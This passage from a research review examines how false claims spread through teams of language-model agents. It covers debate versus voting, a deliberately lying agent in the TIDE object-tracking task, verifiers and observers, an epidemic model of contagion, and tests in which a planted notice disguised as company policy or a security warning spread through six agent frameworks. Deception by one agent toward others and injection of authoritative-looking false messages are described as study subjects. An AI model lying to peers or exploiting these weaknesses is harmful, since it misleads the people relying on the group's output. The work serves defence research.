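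Becker and colleagues made 72 such comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance. After a correction for this, two of the losses with one misinformed agent remained significant under voting, as did ten of the eighteen results with a misinformed majority. All ten were gains. The evidence that debate helps a badly misinformed group is stronger than the evidence that it harms a mostly well-informed one. Even after debate, however, groups in which every agent had read the passage were 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read it.

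The silent-vote baseline matches the debate in exposure but uses far fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A debate used between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens per question, while the silent vote used fewer than 5,000. More votes would not have closed the gap in scores in the GPT-OSS example, because 15 misinformed agents voting silently scored 31.6 per cent, hardly better than three. The prompts also placed the passage differently, within the description of the agent's role in a debate and directly after the question in the silent vote. If models give less weight to a role description, part of the apparent correction in fully misinformed groups comes from the prompt rather than the discussion.

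### What theory predicts

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a reason to expect little from discussion. In its mathematical model, agents update their beliefs according to what their peers say, and each agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates may strengthen or weaken that belief, but these changes cancel out on average, and nearly all the benefit comes from the final vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this result alongside a theorem that gives conditions under which debate can beat a vote. The two are compatible because the martingale result holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of its neighbours.

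Groups come close to that symmetry when no agent is misinformed, but one false passage breaks it. In groups with no misinformed agent, Becker and colleagues found no clear difference between debate and silent voting in 16 of 18 comparisons.

A simple calculation shows why the effect might then change direction. Suppose that the agents, as in the earlier example, are right 90 per cent of the time without the passage and 30 per cent with it, and that discussion moves them all to the group's average. With one misinformed agent, the average is 70 per cent, and a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time instead of 86.4. With two, the average is 50 per cent, and the vote is right 50 per cent of the time instead of 46.8. Averaging removes the majority's advantage in the vote, so it harms a mostly well-informed group and helps a mostly misinformed one. Averaging can't explain why debate helped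 when all three agents had read the passage, since their average would not move.

### Persuasive, or just more often in disagreement?

A group can end up with a false answer because the agent giving it is convincing, or because that agent disagrees with the others so often that it gets many chances to convince them. To separate these two causes, Becker and colleagues looked only at cases where an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, and counted how often the uninformed agent had switched to the other's answer one turn later.

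By this measure, misinformed agents were no more persuasive than uninformed ones. After the first turn, uninformed agents switched to a misinformed agent's answer in 10 to 32 per cent of disagreements, depending on the model and test, and to an uninformed peer's answer in 26 to 71 per cent. This is partly because a dissenting peer that hasn't read the passage is usually right. From the second turn to the third, the two rates did not clearly differ.

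Misinformed agents disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for uninformed agents. This difference affects how many peers an agent can convert. For example, an agent that disagrees with 80 per cent of its peers and persuades 20 per cent of those wins over 16 per cent of all its peers. One that disagrees with 15 per cent and persuades half of those wins over 7.5 per cent. Counting converts would make the first agent look about twice as persuasive, although it is less than half as persuasive in each disagreement.

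Agents would change some answers even without peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) attributes 960 changed answers to peers and 1,923 to reflection alone. The comparison with an uninformed peer partly controls for this, because an agent may reconsider in either case.

The number of agents on each side matters too. In the same paper, GPT-4o was right in 5.6 per cent of cases when none of its four peers had the right answer, 14.0 per cent when one did, 61.2 per cent when two did and 89.2 per cent when three did. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) similarly reports that agents most often abandoned a correct answer when no peer shared it. A verifier that has to work alone is therefore in a weak position, even when it is right.

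In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, only 10 to 36 per cent of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one. The correct majority mostly outvoted these agents rather than persuading them.

### The last speaker, and voting against consensus

Uninformed agents that disagreed with a misinformed agent adopted its answer in the next turn in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, but in no more than 17 per cent when it spoke first. The prompt probably contributes to this difference. It shows each agent a "current solution" and asks it to agree or improve on it, so the last speaker's answer becomes the starting point of the next turn.

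When agents speak in a fixed order, researchers can easily mistake the advantage of speaking last for persuasiveness. In one set of debates, Becker and colleagues always put the misinformed agent last. Llama-3.3-70B agents answering Complex Web Questions adopted its answer in 66 per cent of disagreements and an uninformed peer's in 6 per cent. When the researchers drew the misinformed agent's position at random, its advantage disappeared. They did not test debates in which the order changes from turn to turn.

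Speaking last matters even more under the study's consensus rule, which takes the last speaker's final answer as the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.7 per cent on ETHICS under voting and 67.5 per cent under consensus. With three misinformed agents, consensus was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points better, perhaps because the last speaker can weigh the whole exchange. The better rule depends on how many agents are misinformed, which the designer of a real system rarely knows.

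This version of consensus is loose because no other agent has to agree with the last speaker. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) tested stricter versions that require agreement from more than half of the agents, more than two thirds, or all of them. Under these rules, a single misinformed agent could not decide the answer by speaking last, although it could block a decision that requires unanimity.

Model size may also affect which rule works better. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did better with models of about 8 billion, which tended to settle too early on the first line of reasoning. But a large model isn't enough to make consensus safe, since Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B both did worse under consensus on ETHICS when one agent was misinformed.

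### A warning that helped and a verifier that did not

Becker and colleagues tried two simple defences. In the first, they added a sentence to every agent's task, warning that extra information may be wrong and asking the agent to check it against its own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, accuracy rose by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus, and the gain was statistically clear in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. The warning helped much less when only one agent was misinformed, because the other two already outvoted it most of the time.

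Unlike many tests of warnings, this one included true passages. Under voting, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points when the passage was true or absent, and none of these changes was significant. The warning may still reduce accuracy when passages are true. On ETHICS, true passages could add little accuracy, so ignoring them would have had little effect. Complex Web Questions is a better test, because true passages raised GLM-4.7-Flash's debate accuracy there by 15 points when all three agents read them. The warning reduced that gain by 6 points, but with only 98 questions, its true effect could be anything from a 15-point loss to a 3-point gain.

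The second defence was a verifier, an additional agent that read the transcript after the debate, listed every factual claim that the question did not support, and said whether each seemed plausible. It could not search and was not allowed to reveal its own answer. The other agents received its report just before they gave their final answers and voted. The report changed 2 to 25 per cent of final answers but never raised accuracy significantly, and it lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 7 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 8 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

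For GPT-OSS-120B on WinoGrande, accuracy with the report was 3 points higher than in the original votes, but only 1 point higher than when the agents repeated the final stage without a report. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the second attempt, so any test of a late intervention needs a control in which the agents repeat the stage without the intervention.

There are several reasons not to generalise from this failure. The list mixes useful knowledge with falsehoods, because an unsupported claim may be true and a question that calls for common sense supports very little by itself. The report also came too late to affect the discussion. The prompt for the final answer instructs each agent to extract its solution from what it wrote before without modifying it, so the vote is the agent's main chance to change its answer. The researchers tested the verifier only in groups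 with one misinformed agent, where a majority vote already worked fairly well. The result is weak evidence about how a verifier would perform if it found new evidence and presented it early.

### When no agent knows the whole story

Most of the agents in these debates could answer their questions alone. Discussion is more valuable when each member of a group has a different part of the answer, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) summarises research on hidden profiles, which began with an experiment by Stasser and Titus in 1985. Human groups in this situation spend more time discussing facts that everyone has than facts that only one member has, and they find the right solution less often than groups whose members all have full information. Language models showed many of the same failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks.

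Yan and colleagues added a liar to a task of this kind. Their framework, TIDE, has 120 stories in which people move an object three to five times. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry, then Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah to a green bottle, and Lucas back to the green pantry. Each agent plays one person and is told only what that person saw.

| Agent | What it saw |
|---|---|
| Amelia | Her own move from the pantry to the box |
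| Ella | The turnip in the pantry at the start, and Amelia's move |
| Hannah | Her own move from the box to the bottle, and Lucas's move back to the pantry |
| Lucas | His own move from the bottle to the pantry |
| Mason | The turnip in the pantry at the start, and later Hannah's move |

Nobody saw all three moves, and nobody can tell from their own observations whether the turnip moved again afterwards. Without Hannah, the group needs Lucas for the last move, Mason for the middle one, and either Amelia or Ella for the first. Together, their accounts show that the turnip ended up in the pantry. The researchers checked that in every story the four agents other than the key witness could work out the final location together, but that none could do so alone.

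Every group went through each story twice. In the honest version, Hannah reports that the turnip ended up in the pantry. In the deceptive version, she adds an invented move back to the green bottle. Everything else stays the same, including the other agents' observations and reports. Mason unintentionally supports the lie by truthfully saying that he last saw the turnip in the bottle.

The witness tells one of three kinds of lie, each used in 40 stories. In the first, the witness invents a move. In the second, the witness claims to have seen the object in its old place after the last move. In the third, the witness presents an earlier private report as though it had arrived after the last move. Invented moves did the most damage, and groups recovered best from the misdated reports.

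### Following a group through five checkpoints

The agents gave a private answer at five points: before hearing from anyone else, after reading everyone's testimony, and after each of three rounds of public discussion. They could answer "unknown". In the first round they built possible timelines, in the second they compared them, and in the third they decided what remained uncertain. A majority was three matching votes among the four agents other than the key witness.

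There is good reason to collect agents' answers privately. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), some agents repeatedly introduced a false claim into discussions, and the others were asked for a private answer after each round. In 58 per cent of the turns in which an agent privately gave the false answer, its public message hedged on the claim or ignored it. Counting only public endorsements would have missed most of these turns.

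All five agents in each group used the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, with 360 runs per version. Across these runs, true majorities fell from 72.50 to 14.17 per cent, as mentioned earlier. Grok-4.5 did best when every agent was honest and worst when one lied, a fall of 79 percentage points. The models used little or no extended reasoning, so they may be able to do better than these results show.

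The second checkpoint is especially informative because the agents have read the testimony but not yet discussed it. It serves roughly the same purpose as the silent vote in Becker and colleagues' experiment. The published changes between checkpoints imply the following figures.

| Groups with a majority | After reading testimony | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| For the true location, all honest | 61.7% | 72.5% |
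| For the true location, one liar | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| For the false location, one liar | 27.5% | 43.3% |

About 85 per cent of the final gap in true majorities between the honest and deceived groups existed before discussion began. Discussion then helped the honest groups find the truth, but in the deceived groups it mostly turned uncertainty into agreement on the lie. Discussion may not have caused all of these changes, because agents sometimes change their minds without hearing from anyone, and no group reconsidered its answers three times without talking for comparison.

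### How much should the group have known?

Much of the fall in true majorities may be unavoidable rather than a failure of reasoning. Yan and colleagues told the agents that at most one of them might be unreliable, then checked that every deceptive story left exactly two coherent explanations. Either the key witness is unreliable and the object is in its true location, or the second witness to the last move is unreliable and the object is where the liar says it is, and nothing in the record identifies the liar.

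An agent that reasons well should therefore usually answer "unknown", which the instructions allow when the evidence supports two locations. The 43.33 per cent of groups that reached a majority for the false location clearly erred. A further 42.22 per cent reached no majority or had a majority for "unknown", but many of their agents may have been reasoning properly. The experiment shows that a single liar can stop a group from recovering the truth, but not that a more careful group could have recovered it by talking.

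*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a related test in which the truth was easier to establish. One malicious agent received misinformation based on a news article, while the others each had true but partial evidence from it. Together, the group had enough information to reject the falsehood, and GPT-4.1 recognised every piece of misinformation when given the complete article. But after three rounds of discussion, groups of GPT-4.1 agents retained only 19.3 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 46.5 per cent without the malicious agent.

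### Tracing a testimony

Yan and colleagues also recorded where each public statement came from. Every piece of testimony had an identifier, and agents had to cite the testimony or earlier messages they relied on. A statement references a piece of testimony if its citations lead back to that testimony, and adopts it if the statement also gives the location that the testimony supports.

The researchers compared how the other three agents treated the testimony of the two witnesses to the last move, the key witness and a second witness (Hannah and Lucas in the turnip story). These three agents referenced the two testimonies about equally often. But when the key witness lied, the share of their statements that adopted the lie rose to 70.7 per cent, while the share that adopted the second witness's honest testimony slipped to 25.4 per cent.

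The comparison favours the lie for reasons unrelated to its being false. Hannah can describe two real moves as well as the invented one, whereas Lucas can describe only one. In every story, one or two honest agents also last saw the object where the lie places it, so their testimony fits the false account.

Propagation order measures how far a statement is from the original testimony. If Ella cites Hannah's testimony in the first round, her statement has order one. If Amelia relies on Ella's message in the second round, her statement has order two. If Mason then cites Amelia, his has order three. When several paths lead back to the testimony, the order is the length of the longest one. The highest order in the main experiment is three because agents can cite only messages from earlier rounds.

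Among agents whose statements led back only to the lie, the average order rose from 1.00 in the first round to 1.83 in the second and 2.66 in the third. Among those whose statements led back only to the truth, it was 1.00, 1.44 and 1.33. The agents were thus increasingly citing one another's repetitions of the lie, which add no evidence. But a high order doesn't prove that a claim is attractive, because the liar had instructions to promote its story in every round, which gave the others more messages to cite.

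Of the agents who relied only on the true testimony in the first round, 82.87 per cent had also taken up the false testimony by the second. Only 38.31 per cent of those who began with just the false testimony had added the true one. Among agents with both testimonies, fewer than 45 per cent voted for the true location, so exposure to the truth was not enough to correct them.

### When the liar leaves

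To find out whether the liar has to keep talking, Yan and colleagues reran the 120 stories with GPT-5.5 and removed the key witness before the first round of discussion. In one version the witness left after telling the truth, in another after saying nothing relevant, and in a third after giving the false testimony.

When the witness said nothing, the other four agents reached a true majority in 93 of the 120 stories, so they could usually do without its evidence. When it lied once before the discussion and then left, the number fell to 37, close to the result when the liar stayed. The single false statement therefore caused most of the fall in true majorities.

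Without the liar present, references to the false testimony stopped increasing after the first round, and many more agents continued to rely only on the truth. But honest agents continued to spread the lie, referencing it in 273 statements in the last round and adopting its conclusion in 197.

Repetition can also make a false claim hard to dislodge. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) examined 220 cases in which agents arranging a meeting had accepted a false claim that one participant was travelling all week. When the researchers asked the agents again with the full conversation, 58 per cent of the answers were false. Deleting the single message that seemed most necessary to the error reduced this only to 50 per cent, so most of the support for the belief came from other messages. Deleting a selected set of messages that repeated the claim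 reduced it to 2 per cent, whereas deleting the same number of messages at random reduced it to 41 per cent.

### Observers who added doubt

Yan and colleagues then added three observers who had made no observations of their own. Passive observers read the finished discussion and gave their answers. Over 120 stories, they reached a true majority in 32 and a false one in 18. The four honest participants reached a true majority in 31 and a false one in 51. The observers produced far fewer false majorities even though they needed only two matching votes out of three, a lower threshold than the participants' three out of four.

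Active observers spoke after the participants in every round. False majorities fell by 90 per cent overall, but true majorities fell too, and more groups ended without agreement. The observers referred to both testimonies about as often as the participants did but rarely adopted either. In the second round they tended to return to the original testimony instead of citing other agents' repetitions of it.

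Yan and colleagues accurately describe the observers as cautious but not corrective. Since the record supports two explanations, a reader without new evidence could do no better than be cautious. This caution is useful if the group then checks the pantry, but if the group has to act immediately, the observers may have kept it from making a correct decision in some of the stories.

### Why the two experiments point in different directions

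In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, a true passage sometimes spread better than a false one. On WinoGrande, giving the true passage to one agent produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain from giving it to all three, while the corresponding figure for the loss from the false passage was only 25 to 28 per cent. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the false testimony had the advantage.

The main reason is probably how knowledge was distributed among the agents. Uninformed agents in the first experiment usually knew the answer already, so they could recognise a good correction and outvote a bad suggestion. In the second, only about 7 per cent of votes were correct before the agents heard from one another. The agents knew too little to outvote the liar, and they needed one another's testimony to have a chance of solving the problem. Independent voting is a sensible defence when agents'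 knowledge overlaps, but it is useless when each agent has a different piece of the information needed.

A mistaken agent also differs from a lying one because it can change its mind. On ETHICS, the misinformed agents gave the wrong answer in 53 to 64 per cent of their first messages but in only 31 to 47 per cent by the third turn. Meanwhile, the uninformed agents' rate of wrong answers rose from 16 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent. A liar with a fixed story never changes its answer, but the runs in which it left early suggest that this persistence matters less than one might expect.

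The adoption rates from the two experiments, 10 to 32 per cent and 70.7 per cent, can't be compared directly. Becker and colleagues counted only switches that followed a disagreement, whereas Yan and colleagues counted all statements that cited a testimony and agreed with it, including those by agents that already leaned that way. The experiments also used different models and tasks.

Neither experiment tested a verifier that could search independently. The verifier that listed unsupported claims had only its own knowledge, and the observers had only the record that the liar had already contaminated. A verifier that could open the pantry, or the inspection register in the bridge scenario, would have evidence to tell the two explanations apart. Yu and colleagues let every agent search, but their simulated web contained no refutation.

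Better evidence might still not persuade the group. GPT-4o's poor results with only one correct peer suggest that a group could overrule a verifier that gives only an answer, although a document that the others can check may be more persuasive. Timing could matter just as much. Most of the damage in the turnip experiment occurred when agents first read the testimony, so a verifier that reports after the discussion has to correct false beliefs that an earlier report might have prevented.

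## How a false claim grows and locks in across a network

When an agent accepts a false claim, its messages may persuade other agents to accept it too. Xie and colleagues use a model borrowed from epidemiology to predict whether a claim that starts with one agent will spread or die out, given who reads whom, how often a message persuades its reader, and how often agents drop the claim.

### One round of the model

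The table A records which agents read each other's messages, with entry a_ij equal to 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. Each agent i accepts the claim with probability s_i. The average of these probabilities, S, is the expected share of the group that accepts the claim.

The transmission probability, β, is the chance that a message from an accepting agent makes a reader accept the claim. The abandonment rate, δ, is the chance that an accepting agent drops the claim by the next round, for example because it noticed the mistake or read a correction.

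The chance that agent j both accepts the claim and persuades agent i in a given round is β × s_j, so the chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − β × s_j. If each message is an independent attempt, the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms. Acceptance in the next round comes partly from agents that keep the claim and partly from agents that newly accept it:

s_i(next) = (1 − δ) × s_i + (1 − s_i) × [1 − product over j of (1 − β × a_ij × s_j)]

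While very few agents accept the claim, two messages rarely succeed at once, so the equation is close to a simple sum:

s_i(next) ≈ (1 − δ) × s_i + β × (sum of s_j over the agents that i reads)

If this step repeats, S soon grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + β × ρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table. A small start therefore grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius, the size of the table's largest eigenvalue, measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies as routes get longer. If five agents all read one another, each has four readers, so every extra relay multiplies the number of routes by four and the radius is 4. In a star, four agents exchange messages only with a fifth, the hub. A claim can go from the hub to any of the four agents, but from each of them only back to the hub, so the number of routes multiplies by four every two relays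 and the radius is 2. In a one-way chain, no route can continue past the last agent, so the radius is 0.

In a network of five fully connected agents with β = 0.1, each agent has four neighbours, so the claim grows from a small start unless δ is at least 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If each agent has a 20 per cent probability of accepting the claim, each neighbour has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 probability of persuading it. The probability that at least one of the four does so is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. This affects only the 80 per cent that haven't accepted the claim, so it adds about 6.2 percentage points. How many of the original 20 points remain depends on δ.

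| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor from a very small start | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Share accepting after one round, from 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Share accepting in the long run | 0% | 72% |

### What a verifier changes

A verifier lowers β if it stops messages or discredits them before other agents read them, and raises δ if it persuades agents to drop the claim. In the example with δ = 0.1, it would have to cut β from 0.1 to below 0.025, or raise δ to 0.4, to keep a claim that starts with a few agents from growing. Stopping half of all transmissions would only reduce the long-run share from 72 to about 48 per cent.

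Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, separate the verifier's effects in more detail. When all agents are alike, a claim grows in their model if the following number exceeds 1:

R = share of agents not yet warned × chance that an exposed agent accepts × exposures per reader before the sender is corrected × ρ(A)

The corresponding ratio in the five-agent example is β × ρ(A) ÷ δ = 4. If a verifier warned half the agents in advance, got half of the exposed agents to reject the claim, and halved how long the rest repeated it, the ratio would fall to 0.5. The model also allows agents to forget warnings. If they forget warnings as fast as the verifier issues them, only half the agents are protected at any time.

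### Six agent frameworks and three weaknesses

Xie and colleagues tested six software frameworks for running teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work along a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI arrange agents in a star, and in AutoGen and CAMEL all agents read the same conversation. The researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions and followed it through teams of three or four agents.

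The first weakness is called cascade amplification. In five of the six frameworks, all the agents had adopted the error by the end of every run, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2 per cent had. Teams with a reviewer did not reliably stop the error from spreading. The error came from an agent's own instructions, which it has good reason to trust, so these figures show how an error spreads from a trusted source. They would probably be lower for a stranger's claim.

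The second weakness is that the infection rate depends on where the error enters. In LangGraph, the rate was 100 per cent when the error started with the hub and 9.7 per cent when it started with another agent. In CrewAI, the rates were 100 and 15.9 per cent. A verifier with limited time should therefore check the hub's messages first.

The third is consensus inertia, meaning that a false claim becomes harder to correct as agents build more work on it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. The researchers intervened at step 2, 4 or 6, by which point agents had produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of erroneous material, respectively. More of this material will naturally have accumulated by a later step. Measuring inertia would require giving the same correction at different times and comparing how many agents drop the claim.

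In a separate test, the false claim arrived in an outside message. As a bare statement, it rarely reached the final product, except in MetaGPT on one set of tasks. When the message presented it as company policy or a security warning, the claim reached the final product in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five frameworks, but in only 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. Layout alone doesn't determine how far a claim spreads, because LangGraph has the same star layout as CrewAI, yet the claim reached the final product in 98 to 100 per cent of its runs.

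### Does the model explain the spread?

The researchers fitted the model using the codeword test described earlier, with five agents and 20 trials of five rounds for each layout. They chose the β and δ that best reproduced the average curve.

| Layout | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
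| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

For these layouts, the fitted curves typically differ from the observed ones by 3 to 4 points. But each fit has two adjustable numbers and only four data points to match, so a close match is weak evidence for the model. When the researchers fitted the model to the outside attacks, the typical error rose to about 17 points. A stronger test would be to estimate β and δ from some runs and use them to predict runs with a different layout.

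The chain poses a more basic problem for the condition β × ρ(A) > δ. Its spectral radius is 0, so the condition can never hold, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. The condition describes sustained growth, but a claim can pass from one end of a chain to the other without it. Suppose β is 0.9, δ is 0.1 and only the first of five agents accepts the claim. According to the full equation, average acceptance rises from 20 to 79 per cent in four rounds. It eventually falls to zero because no other agent can persuade the first one again once it drops the claim, but the last agent may have acted on the claim by then.

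Xie and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch. They report how far β × ρ(A) exceeds δ only for a star and a fully connected group. Their fits also start every agent at the same average acceptance, which hides the order in which a claim moves down a chain. In the fitted chain, the first agent can never rise above its starting value because it doesn't read from any other agent. For a chain, it makes more sense to use the full equation and start with the agent that received the claim.

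The fitted β is also supposed to describe the agents separately from the layout, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across layouts. This may be because neighbours' attempts to persuade an agent aren't independent. With β at 0.37, four accepting neighbours together persuade an agent 84 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the single neighbour does in the chain. That would make sense if an agent that ignores one copy of a codeword tends to ignore the other three as well.

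Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told two small models that between 0 and 10 of their 10 peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature. The chance of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few peers, rising steeply, then levelling off. If the peers' attempts to persuade were independent, the first peer to endorse the claim would have the largest effect and each further peer would add less. For one plausible claim, the chance of acceptance reached 50 per cent with 3 expert peers or about 9.4 unreliable ones.

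Part of the S-shape may come from the instructions, which described the agent as tending to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do. But *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) also reports S-shaped curves for agents changing their opinions. If the response is S-shaped, a claim can die out when it starts with one supporter but take over the same group when it starts with five. The growth condition doesn't predict this because it applies only when a claim starts with few supporters.

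In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a single agent, running a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whether it would share a political post when m of the k accounts it followed had shared it. They repeated each question 200 times, then used the answers to predict how posts would spread in networks of 1,000 agents. The predictions were therefore not fitted to the network results they were meant to explain. They closely matched the full simulations, including the fraction of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network.

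Their measurements also show why one β isn't enough. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often badly wrong. The experimental setup partly guaranteed the full method's success, since the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. They also decided whether to share a post, not whether to believe it, and could never withdraw it. An evaluation of ordinary conversations would need to measure how agents respond to the messages they read.

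### How much the layout matters

Niu and colleagues show that the effect of adding links depends on whether it also adds messages. If every link carries its own messages, more links increase exposure. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its readers, adding readers weakens each link, and the condition for the false claim to grow no longer depends on the number of links.

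The test of the first case used six agents running grok-4.3. The average number of neighbours that accepted a planted claim rose from 0.67 when each agent had two neighbours to 1.67 when it had five, but the share of exposed neighbours that accepted it stayed at one third. That share came from the design, because each agent saw reliability ratings for its own source and for the false report and always followed the higher one, and two of the six agents had sources rated below the false report. The experiment confirms that more links can give a claim more opportunities to spread, but it doesn't measure how readily the model accepts false claims.

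Dhayalkar (2026) reports in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* that a network's layout explains almost none of a group's final average belief. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from one peer, and used the results to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Simulated populations based on four of the models came to believe false claims. In real groups of 12 agents, changing the layout moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

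In the large simulations, each agent heard from one randomly chosen neighbour per round, so agents with more neighbours didn't receive more messages. This may explain much of the difference from the results of Xie and colleagues. Every agent also started with an opinion, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when a new claim enters at the hub.

A network's layout can determine whether a group agrees at all. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" could reach agreement in two kinds of network where each agent kept the same neighbours. They never did when the researchers kept changing each agent's neighbours but not how many it had.

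Dhayalkar's results also show that belief in a false claim can grow without an adversary, because some models drift towards agreement with whatever claim they are discussing. Xie and colleagues' model has no term for this drift, which is another reason to include a run without the adversary.

### What makes growth a spiral

The share of agents that accept a false claim can rise over time because each agent passes it to the next, even if no agent hears it back and becomes more convinced. It can also rise because an adversary keeps trying to persuade each agent, even if the agents never talk to one another.

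Baumann and Starnini give a general formula for repeated exposure. If an agent decides again each time another contact shares a post, and f(m) is the chance that it shares when m contacts have done so, then:

chance of having shared after m contacts = 1 − product of (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

In a self-reinforcing spiral, agents that accept a claim create new apparent support for it, which raises acceptance further. In the bridge scenario, one audience agent might accept the forged report and tell a second that the bridge has failed. The second repeats this to the first, which takes it as confirmation. The claim can also return to agents through published text they find in a search, or through their own memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent may store an early error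 as an assumption and later mistake it for corroboration.

Researchers can separate these processes by fixing the adversary's messages in advance and changing only what the other agents read. In the first condition, an exposure-matched baseline, the audience agents read only the adversary's messages, which measures the effect of repeated exposure alone. The second condition adds one-off spread by letting the audience agents read one another as well, but the software delivers only each agent's first endorsement of the claim and arranges the links so that no chain of messages can lead back to an earlier agent. In the third condition, the agents talk freely. If acceptance is clearly higher in the third condition than in the second, repetition and feedback among the agents have increased it.

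The shape of the curve alone isn't enough to identify a spiral. Acceptance in a spiral often accelerates at first, but it can also accelerate if agents need several exposures to the adversary before they accept the claim.

### Measuring growth and lock-in

The following measures describe different parts of the process.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Growth per round | S in the next round ÷ S in this round |
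| Peak share | Highest value of S |
| Final share | S in the last round |
| Time above threshold | Number of rounds in which S exceeds a set level |
| Half-life after correction | Rounds until S falls to half its value at the time of the correction |
| Persistence | S a set number of rounds after the adversary leaves ÷ S just before it leaves |

Growth per round is most useful early on, because it must fall towards 1 as acceptance approaches its ceiling. In the five-agent example with δ = 0.1, it is 1.3 when acceptance starts very low and 1.21 when acceptance starts at 20 per cent. It is undefined when S is zero, so researchers should also report the actual shares.

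Xie and colleagues define false consensus as a state in which S stays above a chosen threshold for a chosen number of consecutive rounds. The duration matters because agents may agree only briefly. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents frequently revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so stopping an experiment at the first agreement can lead researchers to treat a temporary agreement as stable.

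An experiment can also end before a false consensus forms. In the example with δ = 0.1, acceptance starts at 20 per cent, reaches only 44 per cent after five rounds, and first exceeds 60 per cent in round nine.

Averages across runs can hide what happened in each one. An average of 50 per cent could mean that half the agents accepted the claim in every run, or that everyone accepted it in half the runs and no one did in the rest. Chance matters a lot in small groups. A single agent that starts with the claim in the same example has a 16 per cent chance of dropping it before persuading anyone, even though the growth condition holds. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that identical conditions near a tipping point produced groups with very high or very low acceptance. The share of runs that reach false consensus is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

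Agents can also agree on a falsehood without any claim spreading between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes errors that agents share because they run on the same model from errors they adopt by conforming to one another. Having identical agents answer separately reveals the first kind. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that started mostly wrong settled on the wrong answer, and increasing them from 6 to 24 agents didn't help.

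Half-life shows whether a correction lasts. If a verifier stops all further transmission, acceptance falls by half in one round when δ is 0.5, but takes 6.6 rounds when δ is 0.1. If transmission continues, a single correction may have no lasting effect. In the example with δ = 0.1, if a verifier cut acceptance from 72 to 36 per cent and then left, acceptance would climb back to 72. In some runs, acceptance will never fall by half, and leaving those runs out would make corrections look faster than they are.

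The clearest test of lock-in is to remove the adversary, as Yan and colleagues did when their lying witness left before the discussion. Banerjee and Moghaddas did this more gradually with 30 agents. They increased the share of agents that permanently believed a claim until the whole group accepted it, then reduced that share to zero. Acceptance stayed at 100 per cent. This dependence of a group's state on its history as well as its present conditions is called hysteresis.

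They measured the strength of lock-in by the area between the curve on the way up and the curve on the way down. For Qwen2.5-3B, this area was 0.067 for a plausible claim and 0.252 for an implausible one. The area can be small even when lock-in is strong. Mistral-7B had an area of zero for a plausible claim because the group accepted it immediately and kept it, so the two curves were identical. Measuring persistence after removal would have shown the lock-in directly.

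The experiment also made it easy for the belief to survive. Once every agent believed the claim, each saw unanimous support and no new evidence against it. The claims were forecasts that the agents couldn't check, not known falsehoods. The result shows that agreement can sustain itself without outside pressure, but it doesn't show that the agreement would survive a verifier that could check the forecast against a weather report.

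A verifier that only repeats its view may not be enough, though. Dhayalkar added agents, up to a tenth of the population, whose confidence stayed fixed at 95 per cent. They moved the average by at most 0.15, but in several models they made agreement much less frequent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of agreement fell from 100 per cent to zero.

### Stopping or correcting messages between agents

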